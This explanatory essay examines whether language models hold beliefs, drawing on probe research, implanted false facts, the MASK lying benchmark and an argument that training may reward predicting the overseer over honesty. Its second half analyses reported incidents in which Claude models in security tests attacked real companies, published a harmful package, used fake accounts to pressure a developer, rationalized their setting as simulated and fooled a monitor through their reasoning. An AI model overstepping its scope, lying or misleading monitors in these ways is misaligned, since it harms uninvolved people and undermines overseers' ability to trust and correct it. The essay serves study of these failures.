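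They make the point more generally with an equation. For any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is 1. This is correct, but it is less damaging to the method than it looks, because the second term is the probability of the denial of "the sentence is true and has P", while the method scores the negation of the sentence itself. For example, a probe for "true and commonly believed" gives 0 to a truth that hardly anyone believes and 0 to its negation, so the loss for that pair is 1. But few such pairs are likely to appear among well-known facts, so in practice the loss may do little to exclude such a probe.

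The method also cannot measure how strongly a model believes something. Changing a probe's outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 always lowers its loss, even if the model is only 60% confident.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. Some critics had said that a model has none because all it does is predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to saying that an investor has no beliefs because all she does is pursue profit. The investor needs beliefs about companies to make a profit, and a model may need to keep track of what is true to predict text.

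### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it treats negations and combinations of sentences consistently, and does not change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
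- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

The condition of use separates beliefs from information that is present in the activations but that the model doesn't use. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested this condition in 2023 by asking a model whether a statement was true while they changed the activations that seemed to mark it as true into ones that seemed to mark it as false. If this change makes the model's answers worse, the model was probably using those activations. Marks and Tegmark also found some evidence against uniformity, since the direction for truth seemed to differ between negated and non-negated statements about cities.

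Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. They report that large models do well on accuracy and that shifting activations along the probe's direction reliably changes what a model does. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, so the difficulty with negations has shrunk but not gone away.

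The accuracy condition, which requires a representation to be mostly true to count as belief, seems to conflict with truth-independence. But Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on questions where the model ought to be right, much as Davidson's interpreter begins by assuming that people are right about rabbits in front of them. They also want a model's true beliefs to explain why it performs so well. Because a model could be trained entirely on falsehoods, they considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but thought reasonableness was too hard to test.

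Like Davidson's principle of charity, the condition is consistent with truth-independence, but it causes a practical problem. If researchers choose a probe for its accuracy and it later indicates that the model disbelieves some truth, they can't tell whether the model or the probe is wrong. A model trained only on falsehoods would also fail the condition, even if its internal states did everything else that beliefs do.

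### Training a model to believe something false

The obvious remedy is to give a model a false belief and see what the probe makes of it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts of four kinds:

| Kind of falsehood | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
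| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that took the fact for granted. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. They compared this training with stating the fact in a prompt, using the best of 20 persuasive versions, and with editing the parts of the network that seemed to store the true fact.

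They then tested whether the belief affected tasks that didn't mention it. One model had learned that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The trained and prompted models generally used the false facts in such tasks, while the edited models mostly did not.

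The trained and prompted models differed when someone challenged them. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on a false claim and should say what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim. The trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, except when the claim was one of the obvious errors.

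The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could also find the mistake in a text that stated the law when asked to. "It believes that gravity follows an inverse cube law" explains its calculations but not its ability to find the mistake. As with Pierre, we understand the case better if we describe what the model does in each situation than if we insist on a yes or no answer to whether it believes the law.

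Slocum and colleagues also used probes to examine the model's activations. When training had succeeded in implanting a plausible falsehood, the model represented it much like its genuine knowledge, whereas obvious errors and facts supplied by prompts were represented differently. A probe that classifies a falsehood as true because the model accepts it is not detecting truth. It could still be detecting claims that appear in many documents, because the researchers used documents to implant the belief. The oven code is better evidence that the model holds the belief, since a model that had only registered that many texts mention 450°F would have no reason to set the oven to that temperature.

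Training a new model for every false belief is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever fact appears between two markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact between the markers, and then tested it on new facts. They measured the belief rate, the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When a user pushed back, the model abandoned its new beliefs more easily than models trained on a single fact.

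The belief rate excludes answers like "the provided facts say that cakes bake at 450°F". This makes sense if the aim is for the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge, but a believer may also name her source. Ernie, for example, can believe that there is gin in his glass and tell us that he believes it because the bartender said so.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, even in its chain of thought. This raised the belief rate on some tests, but they warn that it also made the rate harder to trust, because a model can learn not to mention the prompt without coming to believe what the prompt says. They therefore measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up in the model's middle layers as it answered. These words came up often when the original model dealt with a false claim, but in the trained model they came up no more than when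 it recalled true facts. This is some evidence that the trained model was not privately rejecting the claim, but it does not show that the model accepted it, since the words would also be missing if the model never considered whether the claim was true.

### Belief, statement and truth

A model may also say something it does not believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests of honesty measure only whether a model's answers are correct. A model that wrongly believes the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5%, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If it knows that the rate was 11.4% but writes in a press statement that it was below 5%, it is lying, even though its belief is accurate.

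MASK contains about 1,500 examples, each with a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. The testers also ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies agree, they count as the model's belief; if not, MASK treats the model as having no belief on the matter. Another language model works out which answer the first model's statement under pressure implies. The first model lies if that answer differs from its belief, and its belief is accurate if it matches the truth. The test for lying does not use the truth, so it works the same way whether the belief is true or false.

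The models of early 2025 often lied. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (correlation −0.60).

MASK relies on something like Kripke's disquotational principle, since it assumes that a model believes what it says when nobody is pressuring it. If a model gave the same false answer to every neutral question, MASK would record that answer as its belief. One group of examples has no neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompt in these examples gives the model the facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else. Ren and colleagues can reasonably assume that the model accepts those facts if they contradict nothing it has learned,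 but Slocum and colleagues' experiments show that a model can use a fact from its prompt without accepting it very firmly.

To test a lie detector, researchers need models whose beliefs they know by some other means. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 models trained to hold beliefs that they deny, and confirmed those beliefs by reading the models' chains of thought. When a prompt told a model to lie, probes and other methods that relied on the model's internal numbers worked better on more capable models. These methods did much worse on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5, but Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs were readable there, which favoured this method. Cooney concludes that present lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

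### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honest ones

Training a model to tell us what it believes would be simpler than looking inside it, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on a model's behaviour can guarantee that it will do so. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the model thinks most likely. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman may give an honest decision that is not truthful.

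Suppose developers train a model to say whether computer code is correct, and an engineer rewards it whenever its answer matches his own judgement. The argument then runs as follows:

1. During training the engineer is always right.
2. A capable model that reports its own best guess gets every reward.
3. A model that predicts what the engineer will think gives the same answers, so it gets every reward too.
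4. If the training method does not favour either model, it may produce the second.
5. Later, someone shows the model code with a bug too subtle for the engineer, and the second model says that the code is correct.

The engineer's feedback has the same weakness as a test of belief that uses only true beliefs. The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in that case, every model that earns the most reward possible in all circumstances will repeat those mistakes.

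The theorem behind the five steps depends on the assumption in step 4, and it shows only that training *may* produce the wrong model. If training is more likely to produce honest models, perhaps because they are simpler, the danger is smaller, but nobody has shown that it is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each variable has exactly one name, and that the model is never wrong about what it observes directly.

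The proof covers only feedback on what a model does, so it might not apply if developers rewarded answers that match a probe's reading. They would first need a probe they could trust on questions they can't answer themselves. The model might also learn to satisfy the probe, as Sutradhar and Roger's model may have learned to satisfy their test.

### Which name goes in the record?

A probe can only score sentences that someone gives it. In 2025, David Chalmers proposed a more ambitious aim, which he called propositional interpretability. The aim is to explain what an AI system does by finding its attitudes to propositions, including both beliefs and desires. We would need both to explain an action in Davidson's way. Ideally, a "thought log" would record all the system's important attitudes as they change.

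Whoever wrote such a log would have to choose words for each entry. If the system were like the ancient astronomer, "believes that Venus is visible this month" would leave out whether it thinks of Venus as Hesperus or as Phosphorus, which is what explains its behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition could make this worse. They want a measurement to give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because both describe the same state of affairs. On Salmon's theory, "Hesperus is visible" and "Phosphorus is visible" also express the same proposition, so a probe that scored them differently would seem faulty, even though it would be right about the astronomer. Friedl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving each variable only one name.

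A probe reads the activations for a particular sentence, so it could in principle distinguish two ways of thinking of one object. But none of the experiments described here compares two names for the same thing, and a difference in scores would mean little unless the model also acted on it. Researchers could test this by implanting beliefs. They could train a model on documents about an invented pianist and others about an invented politician with a different name, then ask it to choose performers for a charity concert and see whether it invites only the pianist. In a second version, they would add documents revealing that the two are the same man. If the probe scored "he can play Chopin" differently for the two names, and the model invited him under only one of them, in the first version but not the second, the probe would have detected how the model thinks of him.

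## Claude and the real internet in 2026: did a false belief explain the actions?

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had to work out afterwards what three of its models had believed while they broke into the systems of real organizations. Each model was taking a security test in which it had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

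| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it | The internet it had reached was simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into a company's system after its own target had shut down | The internet was a replica, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
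| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | The company was real but belonged to the exercise |

On 30 July Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which explained that in most cases the models had acted while "holding a false belief about whether the environment was real". This explanation has the same form as "Bernie drank the petrol because he believed it was gin". Anthropic also used it to assign responsibility, concluding that the incidents were closer to a fault in how the tests were run than to a failure of alignment (whether models act as their developers intend).

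Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic withdrew the explanation. The company now thought it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had found that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. It had also found that the models were reckless, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The paper disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

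### Believing, saying and acting

Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation and went on with its attack. This fits three hypotheses:

- The model held the belief, and the belief caused the attack. It would have stopped if it had thought that the internet was real.
- The model held the belief, but the belief was idle. It would have gone on anyway.
- The model stated the belief without holding it.

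As Davidson pointed out in his argument from "because," someone can have a belief that would make sense of an action without acting on that belief. Researchers can test whether a language model's belief is idle in this way by resampling. They copy the record of a run up to a chosen action, edit the copy, let the model continue from it many times, and count how often it takes the same action.

The method has limits. The edited record still contains any harm the model had already done, which may make the model more likely to continue. In longer reruns, another Claude model had to make up the network's replies. Anthropic used language models to grade most of the results, and it is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

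### Signs of reality

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from action 67 of 1,881, when it was about to commit to its plan to publish the package. In some reruns, the researchers edited what the model had just received from the network to include signs that the network was real, and in others, signs that it was simulated. When the signs pointed to a real network, the share of reruns in which the model mentioned that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went out of bounds stayed at about 45%. In reruns from action 58, before it had done any harm, the model went out of bounds roughly 74% to 89% of the time, whichever signs it saw.

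The belief may still help explain the actions, even though it seems to make no difference here, because a model can mention that its target might be real without thinking this likely. In one rerun Mythos 5 wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". Anthropic also asked at the end of the reruns whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might 17% of the time after signs of reality and 10% of the time without any edits, a difference that could be due to chance. So the edits changed what the model mentioned much more than what it would affirm. If the model would stop only when it thought the internet at least 80% likely to be real, raising its estimate from 5% to 40% would not change its actions, even if the first hypothesis were true.

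A stronger edit did change the model's behavior. After the researchers added a line stating that the target machine was live on the public internet and not simulated, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is evidence that the belief affected the model's actions, since a model that did not care whether its target was real would have had no reason to look for a simulated one.

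However, the result also fits the hypothesis that the model never held the belief. A man who keeps a wallet he found may tell himself that nobody could trace the owner, then hand it in when someone reads out the address inside. He may have believed what he told himself, or he may only have needed an excuse, which he could no longer use. Similarly, the added line would stop a model that sincerely believed the internet was simulated, but also one that only needed to be able to write that it was. To separate these cases, researchers could keep the text the same and change the activations, as Marks and Tegmark did with statements a model treated as true.

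Even a sincere belief would not have excused the model. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that she is harming strangers ought to find out before she continues, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Anthropic had already said in July that the model was wrong to go to such lengths, whatever it believed.

### The pull of the last few steps

Mythos 5 may have continued largely because it had already started. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder, shortly before a harmful action, that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

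| Model's turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model obeyed an instruction it had just received, but a few turns of its own activity were often enough to override that instruction. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". Momentum is a cause of the action but not a reason in Davidson's sense, because having taken three steps does not count in favour of taking a fourth. The effect is compatible with all three hypotheses. If the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that belief may have removed an obstacle to continuing without being what kept the model going.

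### Judging the evidence piece by piece

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet, Anthropic showed each output the model had received during the incident, in isolation, to separate instances of the model. They judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model's chain of thought clearly described incoming evidence as real in only three cases. Anthropic gives this as 1% of all actions, but three out of 1,881 is about 0.2%, so the percentage probably refers to a smaller set. In the remaining cases, the model treated the output as part of the simulation (72%) or did not raise the question (27%).

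This contrast does not prove that the model secretly knew where it was, because the separate instances saw the outputs without the earlier record, in which Anthropic had said that there was no internet access. A model that has good reason to think it is in a simulation should expect realistic outputs, since security tests often include realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out in July. An output is evidence that the internet is real only to the extent that it is more likely with a real internet than with a simulated one. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure of the simulation and then sees ten independent outputs, each twice as likely if the internet is real. The odds that it is real rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. If the simulation would produce every output just as reliably, the odds do not change.

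So Mythos 5 could have assumed that it was in a very good simulation. This assumption may have come naturally, because it is correct in the many simulated environments where Anthropic trains its models. But the simulation would have had to include working payment services and strangers' machines that installed the package. The model also reasoned badly. It treated the 2026 date on the systems as proof that somebody had staged them, and it distrusted genuine security certificates because it did not recognize who had issued them.

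A training experiment suggests that the drive to finish the task contributed to the bias. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of tasks meant to teach it where to stop. Some of these tasks are impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting this. The resulting model's reasoning averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests, on a scale from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased), compared with about 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. It is not obvious why practice at giving up would help if the model had only been overestimating how good simulations are. But the evidence is indirect, because the score also covers other faults, such as reinterpreting an explicit prohibition.

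### A belief that came after the plan

Anthropic also interrupted the record at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, at around action 70, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero at around action 1,400, when the model published the package. Over the same period, the model collected more evidence that the internet was real.

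If the model became firmly convinced that it was in a simulation only after choosing its plan, that belief may explain why it kept going, but it doesn't explain the choice well. The chain of thought shows how the belief may have grown. At action 81, the model remarked that what it was seeing resembled the real internet. At action 82, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and not acceptable, then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. By then it already had a plan that depended on this conclusion.

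Its answers also changed with how Anthropic asked, even though the evidence stayed the same. When Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, acknowledgements of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it retreated to saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or limited what it was doing. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When pressed to justify continuing, it dismissed this figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

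Anthropic infers that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That doesn't quite follow, because people can honestly change their minds under questioning. But in these cases the model had received no new evidence, and the change made it easier to continue. In Davidson's explanations, a belief and a desire lead to an action. Here the intention to act seems to have helped produce the belief, as in self-deception. If so, the model may have held the belief and continued because of it, but we still need to explain why it held the belief, and part of the reason is that the belief let it finish the task.

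### Activations put into English

Anthropic then looked for doubts that the model had not written down. Instead of a probe, it used a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which takes a model's activations and produces a paragraph of English describing them. (Autoencoders in general learn to compress data into a code from which they can rebuild the original. Here the code is ordinary language.)

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA's description indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Another tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. It detected uncertainty words, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation and at 8.2% of positions in comparable sentences.

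The model may therefore have had unspoken doubts. But the word "real" in an NLA's description is ambiguous. One description mentioned a real payment page just after the page had loaded. Someone who knows she is playing a video game may still call a door real because it opens, unlike the doors painted on the walls. Since the word is the NLA's, we can't tell whether the model was distinguishing the real internet from a simulated one or a working page from a broken one. It would help to know how often such descriptions appear when a model is working in a simulated environment, but Anthropic does not give a figure.

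Anthropic examined NLA descriptions for 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them, about 4%, the descriptions repeatedly indicated that the model was rationalizing, for example by building a justification for continuing. Anthropic acknowledges that the NLA may only have summarized the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that it was in a simulation. NLA descriptions also sometimes include made-up claims. Anthropic treats all these results as weak evidence, which seems right.

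### The model that stopped

The case of the internal research model better supports the July explanation. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was in a complete replica. It then took some neighbouring machines to be other competitors' targets and broke into one. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

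In July, Anthropic presented this as the behaviour it most wanted to see. It later reran the model from the point where it had stopped, allowing up to ten more actions each time.

| Change to the record | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral sentence inserted at the start of its reasoning | 14% |
| Inserted sentence said the situation was real | 100% |
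| Inserted sentence said it was a simulation | 0% |

The model always stopped when its reasoning included a statement that the situation was real. The first hypothesis predicts this result, which we would not expect if the belief had no effect on the model's actions. The researchers wrote that statement, so the model may have merely continued in character without changing its belief. But the original belief also affected the model's actions at least partly through sentences in its reasoning, and Smolin and Wilder's experiments showed that a model's reasoning affects its later answers. For such a system, writing down a conclusion may be part of coming to believe it.

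The model went on in 94.5% of reruns even though the unedited record contained the company's real name. It kept believing in the replica despite evidence that should have ended that belief. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But the chances may not be independent, because a model that had explained the name away once might keep doing so. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

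This model had better grounds for its mistake than Mythos 5, because some of its tests gave misleading results, such as replies that seemed too fast to have crossed a real network. Even so, separate instances judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of the real internet, while the model had described only 31% that way. When Anthropic replaced the evidence with unambiguous signs of reality, the model never attacked the real systems, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. Its beliefs determined what it would attack, and its wish to finish the task kept it searching for a target it could believe it was allowed to attack. In other reruns, Anthropic told the model it could end the test without penalty if the environment had failed, and the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

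### The wrong company

Opus 4.7 believed that the company it attacked was real. It came across the company after about 1,800 actions against its assigned target without success, and it described both the website and its users as real. When Anthropic asked at various points whether this was a real operating company, the model said yes 89% of the time, and when asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. Its mistake was to believe, of a company that had nothing to do with the test, that it was the target, much as Ralph believed of Ortcutt that he was a spy. Anthropic noted in its July account that models which recognized a system as real had assumed it was part of the challenge, but its general formula about false belief does not fit this case.

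Several descriptions of the attack were true, including "attacking a real company" and "attacking a company that never agreed to take part". Researchers can use resampling to help find out which of these made a difference to the model, by adding evidence for one description at a time.

| Added to the record | Rate of any action against the company | Rate of actions that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
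| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| Registration showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Note in the user's turn that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model had no permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, because the model already thought it was real and did not count that as a reason to stop. So the model seems to have attacked the company under a description like "attacking the target of the exercise". It knew that it was attacking a real company, but it did not intentionally attack an uninvolved one, just as the man at the switch did not intentionally alert the prowler.

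Unlike the man at the switch, Opus 4.7 had good reason to check. It had guessed that the company belonged to the exercise because it could reach the company from the test network and the names matched. In reruns, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of its reasoning. When Anthropic asked who exactly had authorized it, and whether this covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no such authorization. The question was strongly leading, but a well-founded belief would not have disappeared so easily. The note in the user's turn is also less informative than it looks, because it gave the model an order as well as information.

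The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake in January. It never described its environment as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. It had first tried to abandon the task, and tried seven more times later, but a fault in the test prevented it from doing so.

### When the internet was supposed to be there

Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic counts nine such runs out of 43 in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

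AISI was at first more cautious than Anthropic. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes its researchers as not yet sure to what extent the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". The reasoning AISI later published suggests the model believed this about only some of what it encountered. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote that the website hosting the project was probably "genuinely real", yet apparently took the developers on it to be part of the test.

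The October follow-up investigation is harder to explain as a sincere mistake. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even after it had repeatedly received information that its targets were real people unconnected with the test. It often acknowledged that continuing could do harm. If so, it did not continue because of a false belief about the developers. This is in tension with Anthropic's earlier finding that one unambiguous line stopped the model from publishing its package. The model had different information and a different goal in each test, so neither result shows how it would behave in general.

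Anthropic also replayed part of this incident with Mythos 5 and three other models, starting from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while the other three did so in 0% to 13%. All four had the same evidence, so the evidence alone can't explain what Mythos 5 did.

### What a chain of thought is evidence of

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what actually leads the model to act. Anthropic cites its own tests of Mythos 5 and work by Betley and colleagues (2026) as evidence that models do not always write down everything they are thinking. A chain of thought can be unfaithful because it omits a cause, even if it contains no lie. Nisbett and Wilson's students omitted a cause in this way when they explained their ratings. The experiment with reminders suggests that momentum was a cause that Mythos 5's chain of thought omitted.

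A chain of thought can also affect what a model does without reporting anything the model already believed. Anthropic inserted sentences into the internal model's reasoning, and those sentences determined whether the model stopped. So even if a stated belief causes an action, the model may not have held that belief before stating it.

In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In about three quarters of these, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it took the systems to be real but the people to be bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. This time its belief that it was in a simulation was true, but it would explain the model's actions in the same way as in the original incident. We would expect this pattern if the model needs to believe that nobody real will suffer before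 it does harm, but also if it writes something to that effect whenever it is about to do harm.

Anthropic found that such reasoning can mislead an observer. One of its monitors, a language model that checks records for dangerous behaviour, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it saw only the actions, but only about 1% when it could also read the chain of thought. Anthropic's July account had relied on the same kind of text.

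Chains of thought still have some value as evidence. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real but part of the exercise, and resampling confirmed that the model was influenced by permission and not by whether the target was real. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But that experience is of limited use if nobody has checked the interpretations, and resampling can check them without relying on what the model says about itself.

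### Who has checked the results

Anthropic stood to benefit from the July explanation, because if its models had sincerely believed that they were in a simulation, the main fault was in the configuration of a test rather than in the models. The September assessment is more credible on this point because it is less convenient for the company. In it, Anthropic wrote that leaving some alignment training out of Mythos 5 had probably been a mistake. Its claims that its newest models behave better and that current training methods can probably correct these faults still need independent confirmation. Anthropic also acknowledged that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

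Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of the incidents. The investigation was initially to last eight weeks and give METR access to transcripts and employees. METR has since published two other documents about Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on a report that Anthropic wrote in August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. The second document, from 5 November, is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation of the incidents. It is unclear whether METR has published any findings from that investigation.

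Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read what the model wrote. But editing the transcript and rerunning it requires access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a limited group of approved organizations.
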